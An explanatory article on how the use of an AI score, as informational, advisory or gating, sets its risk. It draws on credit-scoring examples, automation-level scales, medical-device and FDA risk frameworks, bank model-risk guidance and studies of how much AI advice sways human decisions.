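# Informational, advisory and gating AI outputs: how the use of a score sets its risk

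## From a score to a decision

An AI score is a number that a statistical or machine-learning model computes to estimate something not yet known about a case, such as whether a borrower will repay or a machined part will fail. A score is one type of output, a term that covers anything an AI system produces for use, including labels, rankings, summaries and recommendations. An output is informational, advisory or gating depending on how an organisation uses it. For example, a loan applicant's score is informational when a loan officer reads it alongside the rest of the file, advisory when software uses it to propose a decision that the officer still has to make, and gating when a rule uses it to refuse the application without human review.

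Consumer lending is useful for learning the vocabulary because lenders have used scores for decades and regulators have written extensively about them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), large retail stores and finance companies began using credit scoring in the late 1950s, and most of the largest American banks and card issuers were using it by the end of the 1970s.

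### One application, step by step

Suppose someone applies for a personal loan. The lender starts with input data: the applicant's answers on the form, such as income and time in the current job, and a credit record from an agency that collects payment histories. Reporting to these agencies is voluntary in the United States, so a record can have gaps.

A model turns the input data into a score. In a traditional scorecard, each answer earns a fixed number of points, and the sum is the score. Developers set the points using past loans with known outcomes, and a typical model uses eight to fifteen characteristics. The widely used FICO score runs from 300 to 850, and a higher number means a safer borrower. Other systems give a probability of default, so a higher number means a riskier borrower. *CredWise* (2026) describes one of these. Its XGBoost model, which adds up the results of many small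 decision trees, computes a raw probability from 18 features of the applicant. A second function corrects this probability, and the later steps use only the corrected value.

The cut-off is the score at which a rule switches from one action to another. In *CredWise* it is 0.23, so an applicant with a corrected default probability of 0.24 gets the label "predicted default", and an applicant with 0.22 does not. The system also sorts people into low risk (below 0.15), medium risk (0.15 up to 0.30) and high risk. The label doesn't show that both applicants are in the medium band, or that the applicant at 0.24 is, by the model's estimate, about three times as likely to repay as to default.

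Once a score has been given a label, the lender still has to decide what to do. The rules, people and systems that turn an output into an action make up the downstream logic, which differs between lenders. Each lender sets its own cut-off. Some refuse everyone on the wrong side of it, while others lend to them at a higher interest rate. In June 2007 the average rate on a thirty-year American mortgage was 5.99% for borrowers with FICO scores of 760 or more, and 9.56% for those with scores between 500 and 579. Some banks have an employee review every application whose score falls within a set band, according to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024). The FDIC insures American bank deposits and supervises many of the banks, and this text is a chapter of its examiners' manual that dates from March 2007.

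The lender learns whether a borrower repaid or defaulted only months or years later, and only for loans it made, so it doesn't learn whether a refusal was right. Lending to refused applicants to find out would cost too much, so developers make assumptions about how they would have behaved, a procedure known as reject inferencing. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) partly got around this problem by checking how rejected mortgage applicants went on to pay their other debts, such as car loans.

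### Two ways to be wrong

A false rejection stops a case that should pass, and a false acceptance passes one that should not. If a lender refuses 20 out of 100 applicants, and 15 of the 20 would have repaid, it has made 15 false rejections. If 3 of the 80 applicants it accepts then default, it has also made 3 false acceptances. The lender will notice the 3 defaults because they cost it money, but it will probably never learn that 15 of the people it refused would have repaid.

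Moving the cut-off trades one error for the other. The table uses default rates that the Federal Reserve reprinted in 2007 from Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score. They cover accounts opened between October 2000 and April 2001. "Default" means being at least ninety days behind on payments, or having another serious mark on the record, by October 2002.

| FICO score | Defaults per 1,000 new loans | No default per 1,000 |
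|---|---|---|
| Below 520 | 410 | 590 |
| 520–559 | 284 | 716 |
| 560–599 | 225 | 775 |
| 600–639 | 158 | 842 |
| 640–679 | 89 | 911 |
| 680–719 | 44 | 956 |
| 720 or more | 10 | 990 |

Even in the lowest band most borrowers did not default. A lender that puts its cut-off at 680 avoids 89 defaults for every 1,000 applicants between 640 and 679, and turns away 911 people who would have paid. If it lowers the cut-off to 640, those 911 false rejections disappear and 89 false acceptances take their place. (The real trade is probably somewhat worse than this, since the figures describe people whom some lender had already chosen to accept.)

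The better cut-off depends on what each error costs. Suppose a false acceptance costs λ times as much as a false rejection, and an applicant has a probability p of defaulting. The expected cost is p × λ for accepting and 1 − p for refusing. These are equal when p = 1/(1 + λ), and the lender should accept applicants below that value. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) uses the same formula to decide when a factory should approve a manufacturing process. If a default costs ten times as much as a lost good customer, the limit is 9.1%, and the 640–679 band just passes. If it costs twenty times as much, the limit is 4.8% and the cut-off moves up to 680. By the same formula, a cut-off of 0.23 suits a lender for whom a default costs about 3.3 times as much as a lost good customer.

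### Base rate and calibration

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event happens. If 50 of 1,000 applicants would default, the base rate is 5%. For comparison, Bloomberg Law's *US Consumer Delinquencies Jump to Highest in Almost a Decade* (2026) reports that 4.8% of outstanding American household debt was behind on payments at the end of 2025, although that is a share of dollars, not people.

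A low base rate makes a model look better than it is. If 50 of 1,000 borrowers would default, a lender that accepts everybody is right 95% of the time. A model that catches 80% of the defaulters and wrongly flags 10% of the good borrowers would flag 40 defaulters and 95 good borrowers, so about 70% of the people it flags would have repaid. With a base rate of 20%, the same model would flag 160 defaulters and 80 good borrowers, so only a third of the people it flags would have repaid.

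A model is calibrated if its predicted frequencies match the actual ones, so among 1,000 people with a predicted risk of 5%, about 50 should default. A poorly calibrated model can still rank people correctly. Most credit scores are only rankings, and lenders need a separate chart to translate a score into a risk. In an FDIC example, a bank's chart shows that 1 in 20 borrowers with a certain score will default, but 5 in 20 actually do. The ranking may still be sound, but a bank that set its cut-off for a 5% risk is taking on a 25% risk and needs to recalibrate or move the cut-off.

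How exact calibration must be depends on the decision. If a rule treats everyone below 10% alike, confusing 3% with 4% changes nobody's treatment. Clinicians and other users tend to act on risk categories, so *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes testing calibration over whole ranges of predictions, such as everything above a cut-off. The proposed measure is based on the worst-calibrated range, so that users with different cut-offs can rely on it.

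### Three kinds of error in a score

Random noise raises some scores and lowers others. Suppose the cut-off is 680 and an applicant would score 700 on perfect data. If noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the applicant falls below the cut-off about 2 times in 100. With a standard deviation of 22 points, this rises to about 18 times in 100. The point values are invented, but the ratio between the two standard deviations comes from Blattner and Nelson, who estimated that noise in the credit scores of minority mortgage applicants in the United States has a standard deviation 2.2 times that of other applicants. They traced much of the gap to thin credit files, which have few loans or few years of history. Training a separate model for each group hardly helped, which suggests that better software alone will not close the gap.

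Noise matters mostly near the cut-off. An error of 20 points doesn't change the decision for someone who scores 800 when the cut-off is 680. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* reports the same pattern in factory data. When the approval rule took measurement uncertainty into account, the verdict changed almost only for dimensions whose estimated capability (how comfortably a process keeps within tolerance) was already close to the threshold.

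A shift moves many scores in the same direction at once, or changes the risk that a given score stands for. The pandemic caused such a shift when many lenders let mortgage borrowers skip payments and credit reports treated the skipped payments as made. Between March 2020 and spring 2021, the scores of borrowers who used this relief rose by 14 points on average, and by 57 for those who started below 620, according to Liberty Street Economics (2021), the New York Fed's research blog. A borrower at 600 could therefore clear a cut-off of 640 a year later without making a mortgage payment in between.

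The late payments that followed fit the idea that some of these scores were too high, but they do not prove it, because the end of income support would have pushed late payments up in any case. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) reports that by the third quarter of 2023 late payments on car loans and credit cards had passed their pre-pandemic rates, and that the rate for subprime car loans was the highest since 2000. *The Role of Credit Scores*, an analysis from the St. Louis Fed, finds a high rate of late card payments among people whose scores had improved in the pandemic, and treats this as suggestive evidence that they differ from people who improved their scores in earlier years.

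A lender can also cause a shift itself. The New York Fed recently replaced one credit score with another in its own data. Both scores run from 300 to 850 and correlate very highly, but they give the same person different numbers. A bank that made the same switch and kept its old cut-off would unintentionally change its lending standard. Unlike noise, a shift is often simple to correct once someone notices it, because one adjustment of the cut-off can remove much of it.

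Scores can also be missing or out of date. Kambara and Luce (2025) report on how common this is in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, written for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator. In December 2020, 2.7% of American adults had no credit record, 3.9% had a record with too little in it to score, and another 5.9% had one with no recent activity. Together, these groups made up one adult in eight. A lender still needs a rule for applicants like these, and if that rule counts a missing score as a fail, every good borrower among them becomes a false rejection.

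A score can also look normal when some of the data behind it is missing. When a bank does not report a card's credit limit, a scoring model may use the customer's highest past balance instead. Someone who owes $900 on a card with a $3,000 limit is using 30% of the limit. If their highest past balance was $1,000, the model computes 90%, and the score drops.

### The same error on a screen and behind a refusal

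The model described earlier wrongly flags 95 good borrowers in every 1,000 applicants and misses 10 defaulters. If a bank manager only views its scores on a screen to follow how the mix of applicants changes from month to month, the errors may distort the picture slightly, but nobody loses a loan. If the bank connects the same scores to a rule that refuses every flagged application, the error rate stays the same, but 95 in every 1,000 applicants are refused loans they would have repaid. An organisation therefore cannot judge how risky a score is from its error rate alone.

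American bank supervisors take a similar view. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, ties a model's risk to its purpose and how much weight its output carries in business decisions, as well as to how it is built. Even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it, and similar models may pose different risks at different banks. The guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new.

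A score can still be risky when a person formally makes the final decision, because in practice the score may determine it. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) considers a bank employee who decides on a loan after seeing an AI system's credit assessment. He argues that many of the discrimination risks are similar to those of full automation, because people may follow a computer's advice blindly, lack the time and skill to question it, or prefer to shift responsibility to it.

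The risk of a score depends on how often it is wrong and what role it plays in the decision, both officially and in practice. It also depends on how the rules, people and systems that receive the score increase or reduce the harm from its errors.

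## What makes an output informational, advisory or gating

An output is informational, advisory or gating in relation to a particular decision, so classifying it requires naming that decision first. A score that sends a loan application to a senior officer determines who reads the file, but may not determine anything about the loan itself. The three terms draw on several older scales, rather than a single standard. Engineers and medical regulators developed those scales for their own purposes.

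### Definitions and tests

An informational output describes something without proposing a decision on the case. "This applicant has a 12% chance of defaulting" is informational if nothing else comes with it. An advisory output proposes or evaluates a decision that a person must still make. Examples are a recommendation to refuse the loan and a note that an officer's draft approval breaks the bank's lending policy. A gating output starts, blocks or routes the next step unless someone intervenes.

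An output is advisory rather than informational if it proposes or evaluates something about the case at hand. Giving general information is not enough. A page that lists a bank's loan products is informational, while a message that picks one of them for a particular applicant is advisory.

An advisory output has no effect until someone acts on it, whereas a gating output takes effect even if nobody does. Suppose a loan officer goes home just after the output appears. The output was advisory if the application is still waiting when she returns, but gating if the software has already sent the applicant a refusal letter. A gating output doesn't have to contain a visible proposal, since the officer and the applicant may never see the number that triggered the letter.

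| Role | Does the output propose or evaluate a decision on this case? | What happens if nobody acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | No | Nothing follows from the output |
| Advisory | Yes | The case waits for a person |
| Gating | Sometimes | The next step starts, stops or changes course |

### Levels of automation

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long asked what happens if nobody acts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave engineers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It includes a ten-level scale from earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. At level 1 the person does everything without help. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out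 its suggestion if the person approves (management by consent). At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion in time (management by exception). From level 7 upwards the computer acts by itself, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports to the person afterwards.

Outputs change from advisory to gating between levels 5 and 6. A person who does nothing rejects the suggestion at level 5 but accepts it at level 6, even though the screens can look almost the same, with one suggestion and two buttons.

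The rest of the scale fits the three categories less well. Levels 2 to 4 are all advisory. Levels 7 to 10 are all gating, although they differ in whether the system reports what it has done, which would matter a great deal to a supervisor. Informational outputs have no level of their own, because level 1 means no help at all and level 2 already offers options. They fit better into another part of the 2000 model, which divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A credit score, for example, automates much of the analysis and may leave the choice and the action to a person.

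Informational outputs correspond only roughly to the first two stages, advisory outputs to the choice and gating outputs to the action. For example, a filter that drops incomplete applications before anyone reads them belongs to the information stage but still ends cases.

Such ladders also may not describe real work well. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In a reply to another researcher, Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often differ from what happens in practice. The same caution applies to the three roles, since an officer who must approve each suggestion may do so without reading it.

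### The medical software scale

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published a scale with names that sound much closer to the three roles. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers software that has a medical purpose and is not part of a hardware device, such as a phone app. It grades the software by how significant its information is to a healthcare decision:

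- Software that informs clinical management gives information that will not trigger an immediate or near-term action.
- Software that drives clinical management helps with treatment or diagnosis, or picks out early signs of disease, and so guides the next test or treatment.
- Software that treats or diagnoses gives information for an immediate or near-term action, sometimes through a connection to another device.

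The grade and the seriousness of the patient's condition together give a category from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

| Condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives | Informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The scale sorts software by how directly its information leads to action, while the three roles depend on who has to act, so the two classifications can differ. One of IMDRF's examples in category IV, the top category, is software that analyses brain images in acute stroke, where doctors must quickly tell a blocked vessel from a bleeding one. If the software only names the type of stroke, its output is informational for the treatment decision, because a doctor still has to order the treatment.

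A sleep app in category III shows the opposite mismatch. It uses a phone's microphone to detect interrupted breathing and sounds a tone to rouse the sleeper. The tone sounds without a human decision, so the output is gating, but IMDRF ranks the app below the stroke software because the condition is usually less urgent. The lowest grade doesn't match "informational" either, because it includes software that lists treatment options for a disease, and a list chosen for one patient is already advice.

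Risk scores appear in three of the four categories. Software that predicts the risk of migraine in healthy people is in category I, a score for stroke or heart disease is in category II, and a score for colorectal cancer in a high-risk population is in category III. All three turn a person's data into a number, and their categories differ largely because the diseases do. The category therefore already includes consequence, the harm that follows if the decision is wrong. The informational, advisory and gating roles leave consequence out, and some regulators rate it separately from influence.

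IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the scale with a list of features that manufacturers can use to describe their software, including its degree of autonomy. A non-autonomous output is something the user considers when making a decision. A supervised output takes effect without approval, while a user watches and can stop it. An autonomous output takes effect without user intervention. Conditionally autonomous software acts alone only on some results, for instance by filtering out normal findings and calling a clinician for abnormal ones.

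This is close to the test of what happens if nobody acts, because everything above "non-autonomous" is gating at least some of the time. But it does not separate informational from advisory outputs. The document's list of output types does not separate them either, since it puts a probability and a recommended dose in the same class.

Conditional outputs, whose role depends on the score, are common outside medicine. A bank might automatically approve every applicant above 720 and leave the rest to an officer, who sees the score but no recommendation. The score is gating for an applicant at 750 and informational for the credit decision on an applicant at 690.

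### Influence

An output's role depends on who proposes, who decides and what happens by default. Its influence is how much the final decision changes when the output changes and the case stays the same. If an officer would approve a case when the output is "approve" and refuse the same case when it is "refuse", the output determines the outcome. If the officer would approve either way, the output has no influence on that case, even if the screen displays it prominently.

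An organisation can estimate the average influence of an output on decisions by showing different outputs to comparable groups of staff who handle the same cases. The comparison needs groups because nobody can observe how one person would decide the same case at the same moment under two different outputs.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) uses the idea of potential decisions and points out that people's reactions to a recommendation depend on the whole rule that produces it. If an algorithm recommends hiring every candidate, a manager may react to "hire" differently than if it recommends only a few. The reaction may also depend on the interface, how the rule was explained and the manager's experience with it. An estimate of influence therefore applies only to the set-up in which it was measured, and an organisation that redesigns the screen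 should measure again.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) defines influence differently, as the weight an AI system's output has relative to other evidence, such as expert judgment or operational data. A bank can estimate this weight from its written procedures before anyone uses the system, but the estimate may differ from what a test of influence would find. For example, a lending policy might list the score as one of six factors, while officers change their decision almost every time the score changes.

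### Why agreement is a poor measure of influence

Suppose a system recommends a decision on each of 100 loan applications, and loan officers decide the applications without seeing the recommendations. Their decisions match the recommendations in 90 cases. A comparable group decides the same applications with the recommendations on screen, and their decisions match in 95.

In most of the 95% of cases where the officers agreed with the recommendation, they would have reached the same answer without seeing it. A manager who knows only the second figure might wrongly think that the system settles all of them. If no decisions moved away from the recommendation, showing it changed 5. If some did, the number is higher, up to a maximum of 15, with 10 decisions moving towards the recommendation and 5 moving away. Showing the recommendation therefore changed between 5% and 15% of the decisions.

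Researchers call the share of decisions that match the AI's advice the agreement fraction. The switch fraction measures how often people change their first decision after seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found eight studies that used each measure. It defines the switch fraction as a percentage of decisions, while *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes it as the share of initially disagreeing decisions that people change to match the AI. In the loan example, if nobody moved away from the recommendation, the switch fraction is 5% of all decisions but 50% of the 10 decisions that started out in disagreement.

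Agreement and switching can differ widely. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants received advice from panels of AI advisers. On one task, the agreement fraction was 0.85 and the switch fraction 0.38 when the panel was not unanimous. When the panel was unanimous, agreement rose to 0.94 and switching to 0.67. Measuring only agreement would have missed most of this change in behaviour.

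Researchers can measure switching only if they know what the person would have decided alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes that the person can form a prediction of their own and that the researcher has access to it. This assumption fails in many workplaces, because the score is already on the screen when the officer opens the file. Even when the first decision is recorded, researchers can't infer reliance if that decision already matches the advice, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes.

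When first decisions are missing, a comparison group can partly replace them. For some of its data, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes the share of people without AI who disagreed with the recommendation, then calculates how much of that disagreement the advice removed. In the loan example, the comparison group disagreed in 10 cases and the net change is 5, so the rate is again 50%. The method sets the rate to zero wherever people moved away from the recommendation, so it measures acceptance of advice but does not capture cases where advice backfired.

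Decisions about amounts need another measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "weight of advice", which measures how far people shift their answer towards the AI's. If an officer plans a credit limit of $10,000, the software proposes $6,000 and she settles on $8,000, she has moved half the distance, so the weight of advice is 0.5.

None of these comparisons shows how people would have responded to the opposite recommendation, which matters to anyone worried about errors. In 90 of the 100 loan cases, the officers and the system agreed independently, and comparing hidden and visible recommendations cannot show what the officers would have done if the system had disagreed with them. To find out, the bank can take closed or invented cases and reverse the recommendation. Suppose the officers' decisions now match the original recommendation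 in only 60 of 100 cases, down from 95. Reversing the output has changed at least 35 decisions, seven times the net effect of showing it.

Both results can be true of the same system and the same staff. The recommendation changes few decisions when it agrees with what officers already think, but many when it is wrong. The bank should include only a few reversed cases, because officers who see many absurd recommendations will start to distrust all of them, and the test will then underestimate the system's normal influence.

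If the recommendations are better than the officers' own judgment, the bank may want officers to follow them, so high influence is not bad in itself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that the agreement fraction and the switch fraction can't show whether the influence is good or bad, because neither records whether the advice was correct.

### Hard examples

A score with no recommendation is normally informational. It becomes advisory if the lender's handbook tells officers to refuse anyone below 640, because a score of 610 then amounts to a proposal to refuse. The classification therefore has to take into account the instructions staff receive about the output. Colours are harder to classify, because a red background may only mean "high risk", or staff may have learned to treat it as "refuse". The lender can check by showing some officers the same scores without the colour.

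An argument can also be advice without ending in a recommendation. In the experiment in *Personalized to Persuade*, participants said whether they would approve a budget that experts had recommended, talked to an AI assistant and then answered again. The assistant argued that the budget was too high but didn't recommend a decision. The researchers still counted a switch to rejection as following its advice. The argument fits the definition of an advisory output too, because "too high" is an evaluation of the decision to approve. A plain list of what similar projects had cost would have been informational, although a one-sided choice of projects could have swayed participants just as much.

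A ranked queue can have two roles at once. Suppose software ranks 200 job applications, and a recruiter reads the top 50 and fills the post from them. For those 50 candidates, the ranking is one piece of information among others. The other 150 lose their chance because nobody reads their applications, so for them the ranking is gating. The cut-off isn't written down anywhere. It depends on how much time the recruiter has, and may fall at 30 in a busy week. If the recruiter read all 200 applications before choosing, the ranking would determine only the order of reading, which matters little unless delay does harm.

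The role of a pre-filled answer depends on what happens if nobody acts. Suppose an insurance form opens with "reject" already selected. The selection is advisory if the form stays open until a clerk presses "submit", but gating if the system submits all open forms at midnight. The clerk sees the same form in both cases. Her habits affect how much the selection influences decisions, but not its role. The insurer can measure that influence by pre-selecting "accept" on a random sample of test claims.

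An alert that the user can dismiss may be advisory or gating. A warning about a high dose is advisory if it appears beside the prescription and the doctor can carry on working. It is gating if the prescription cannot go through until the doctor closes the warning. This puts a warning that closes with one click in the same group as an automatic loan refusal. The grouping is open to some objection, which is a reason to report an output's influence along with its role. If doctors immediately close every warning without changing a prescription, the warning is gating but has no influence on the dose.

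A refusal that the applicant can appeal is still gating, because it takes effect before anyone reviews it and stands for everyone who does not appeal. In the earlier lending example, the model wrongly flagged 95 good borrowers in every 1,000 applicants. If 10 of them appeal and 8 succeed, 87 remain without a loan. An appeal also leaves the work of correcting the error to the applicant, who knows less about the score than the lender does. Whether a right of appeal satisfies the law is a separate question.

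Three departments of a bank may use the same score in three roles. The finance department averages it across all customers to track the state of the loan book. Branch officers receive a recommendation to approve or refuse, which software derives from the score. The online credit card service automatically refuses everyone who scores below 640. If a mistake in a credit record lowers one customer's score from 660 to 630, the finance department's average hardly changes. A branch officer has a chance to notice the mistake in the file and ignore the recommendation, but the card service refuses the customer within seconds.

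The model, the score and the error are the same in all three departments, so the output's role must depend on how each department uses it. Similarly, IMDRF treats two otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use as distinct devices. Kandikatla and Radeljić also attribute the risk to using a system for a specific question, rather than to the system itself.

IMDRF's approach, however, relies on the manufacturer's intended use, and an organisation can depart from that without telling anyone. If a branch manager lets the software carry out its own proposals while two officers are on holiday, an advisory output becomes a gating one, even though the model hasn't changed. A bank that keeps a register of its models would need a separate entry for each use of the score, and would have to update it whenever the default changes.

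## How organisations assign the role and rate the risk

Once an organisation knows the role of an output, it has to decide how much checking that use needs. Reviewing every use to the highest standard would be slow and expensive, so regulators and institutions reserve the strictest checks for uses where the output strongly influences the decision and a mistake would do serious harm. The six steps below combine parts of schemes from American drug and bank regulators and from Stanford University.

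1. List every use of the output.
2. Assign a role to each use: informational, advisory or gating.
3. Rate the consequence of a wrong decision.
4. Ask whether anyone would notice an error, and whether anyone could undo it.
5. Set checks that match the answers.
6. Name the events that force a new rating.

### Listing the uses

American banks commonly keep an inventory of the models they use or are developing, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

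An inventory of models can miss the rule that makes a score gating. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, and deterministic rules and software with no such theory behind their design or use. A credit score fits the definition, but a rule such as "refuse every applicant below 640" may not, because it only compares two numbers. Yet the lender uses that rule to decide whom to refuse. If it raised the cut-off to 680, it would turn away many more people who would have repaid, without any change to the model.

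Whether the rule falls outside the definition depends on how the bank chose its cut-off. If the bank calculated it from the costs of a default and of a lost customer, the rule has economic theory behind it and arguably counts as a model or part of one. If a manager copied the cut-off from a competitor, the rule has no theory behind it, so the definition, read literally, exempts it even though the cut-off was chosen with less care.

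The guidance partly makes up for this. Under a footnote, a bank's ordinary risk management should determine the controls for any tool, process or system that the guidance does not cover. A model's risk also depends on how the bank uses it, so a full description of a credit score's use would have to mention the refusal rule. But a bank does not have to list the rule in the inventory. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance. It also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

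A bank can record the score, the cut-off and the action that follows as a single entry, so that anyone who wants to change the cut-off has to reopen the entry.

Public bodies can also list systems instead of uses. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries in the AI register that Canada's federal government published in November 2025. The register fields they list include each system's users, capabilities, data sources and developer, but not the part its output plays in a decision. One of the systems, CANChat, is a chatbot from the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, and several other departments have adopted or adapted it. The risk of using such a chatbot differs depending on whether it summarises public reports or case files.

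### Influence and consequence in drug development

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, proposes a method for rating AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first writes down the question it wants to answer. It then describes the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will help answer the question, before rating the risk. The method does not apply to drug discovery, or to office tasks, such as drafting documents, that do not affect patients, drug quality or study results.

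Model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence, and increases with either one. Model influence is how much the AI model's evidence contributes compared with the other evidence on the same question. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be. The FDA drew these ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices.

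The FDA illustrates the method with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose, though some turned out to be at low risk. The company now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from lab values and other characteristics, and to send those at low risk home. The model alone determines who goes home, so its influence is high. A participant sent home by mistake might have the reaction where nobody can treat it properly, so the consequence is also high. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

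Asking a doctor to sign each decision would not necessarily change this rating. Under the FDA's definition, a model's influence falls when the decision also draws on other evidence, such as the doctor's own examination of the participant. A doctor who looks only at the model's result before signing adds no such evidence, so the model's influence stays the same.

Drug B is an injection that comes in multi-dose vials. An AI system analyses images of every vial to check the fill level. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, such as when a nurse cannot draw up the full amount on the label, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before releasing it. The FDA rates the AI system's influence as low because it is not the only basis for release, and rates the model risk as medium.

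The sample test lowers the influence rating but not the consequence rating, because an underfilled vial is just as dangerous once it reaches a hospital. The FDA tells companies to rate the consequence without considering how they use the model. This keeps them from counting the same safeguard twice.

The FDA does not appear to have finalised the guidance. Its web page labels the guidance a draft and "Not for implementation", and Drug Discovery News lists it as pending. Leadership changes at the agency may delay it. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, have both left. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact for questions, said it was unclear who now leads the agency's AI efforts.

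The FDA's drug centre is also planning new draft guidance that could affect a system like the one for Drug B. The FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) lists a draft on the quality of AI in drug manufacturing. In July the centre added another on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026).

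In August 2026 the FDA's device centre proposed, for discussion, a scheme for generative AI that comes closer to the three roles. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two axes. One runs from purely informational outputs to fully autonomous action, and the other from limited to severe consequences of relying on a wrong output. A function that only gives a risk score ranks differently from one that strongly recommends an action. The centre has not committed to this approach, and Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) counts 26 questions on which the centre wants comments.

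The two FDA schemes could rate the same output differently. If a risk score is the only evidence a doctor has, its influence is high under the drug guidance, but it would rank near the bottom of the device centre's activity axis because it doesn't specify what the doctor should do. An organisation that records both the role and the influence of an output would identify such a case.

### Noticing and undoing an error

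In a footnote, the FDA recommends that companies consider how severe and how likely an adverse outcome would be. It adds that some risk-management tools also include the ability to detect the harm. Stanford's tiers, described below, depend partly on whether people can reverse what a system does.

Both can matter as much as severity. If a system makes n errors, people notice a share d of them, and they manage to undo a share r of those they notice, then n × (1 − d × r) errors remain. For example, a bank's fraud system wrongly blocks 100 card payments. Ninety-five customers complain, the bank lifts the block for 90 of them, and 10 errors remain. The same bank wrongly refuses 100 loans. If 10 applicants appeal and 8 succeed, as in the earlier lending example, 92 errors remain. Even if one wrong block did as much harm as one wrong refusal, the refusals would leave about nine times as much lasting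 harm. (The formula ignores harm done before the correction, which may be the larger part when an error leads to surgery or an arrest.)

A check may also catch one kind of error and miss another. In the Drug B example, suppose the manufacturer tests 50 vials from a batch of 10,000. If a badly adjusted machine underfills 1,000 vials, the sample will contain at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If the machine underfills only 20 scattered vials, the sample will miss all of them about nine times in ten.

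The FDA's rating of low influence therefore makes sense for faults that affect much of a batch. For scattered faults, the AI system is nearly the only check, so a manufacturer worried about them should rate the system's influence as high. The manufacturer could do this by splitting the FDA's question into one about the batch and one about the single vial.

### Whose losses count

Bank regulators judge a model's consequences by their effect on the bank. In SR 26-2, a model's exposure is how significant its output is to the bank's business decisions, which a bank can measure by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Its purpose is a judgment about what the model is for, including the nature and importance of that use. A model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't. Exposure and purpose determine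 the model's materiality, and more material models warrant stricter oversight. The bank considers materiality alongside the model's inherent risk, which comes from its assumptions, complexity and data.

Exposure resembles the FDA's model influence but also includes the scale of the business. A score that determines the outcome of every application for a small loan product could have very high influence but low exposure.

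The guidance defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, such as losses and errors in the bank's financial statements, which is a weakness for anyone who wants to protect applicants. A bank could reasonably call the model for its smallest loan product immaterial, even if the applicants have nowhere else to borrow. An organisation that follows the six steps should rate the harm to the people in the cases separately from the harm to itself, and use the higher rating.

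SR 26-2 recommends that banks also assess model risk in aggregate, including dependencies among models and their reliance on the same data, assumptions or methods. The FDA's method can miss these shared risks when it is applied to one model at a time. For example, a bank might closely review only models that affect more than $500 million of loans, and have three models that each affect $200 million. None of the three would get a close review, but if they all use the same estimate of applicants' income, one fault in that estimate affects $600 million of loans. To find such cases, the bank has to record in its model inventory where each model gets its inputs and which other systems use its output.

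### Matching the checks to the rating

Stanford's *Know Your Risks* sorts AI systems into three tiers, each adding checks to those of the tier below. Low-risk systems provide information for internal use, can only read data, or do things that people can easily reverse, and their owners complete a checklist. Moderate-risk systems inform internal decisions or use other software in a limited way. They also need regular monitoring, accuracy tests and a way to pass cases to a person. High-risk systems can change sensitive records, act without human oversight or do things that are hard to reverse. For these, Stanford adds human oversight, a yearly review and a tested way to shut them down. Its examples of high-risk systems include student admissions screening and medical diagnosis aids. A diagnosis aid may only advise a doctor, so a system can be rated high-risk without having a gating role.

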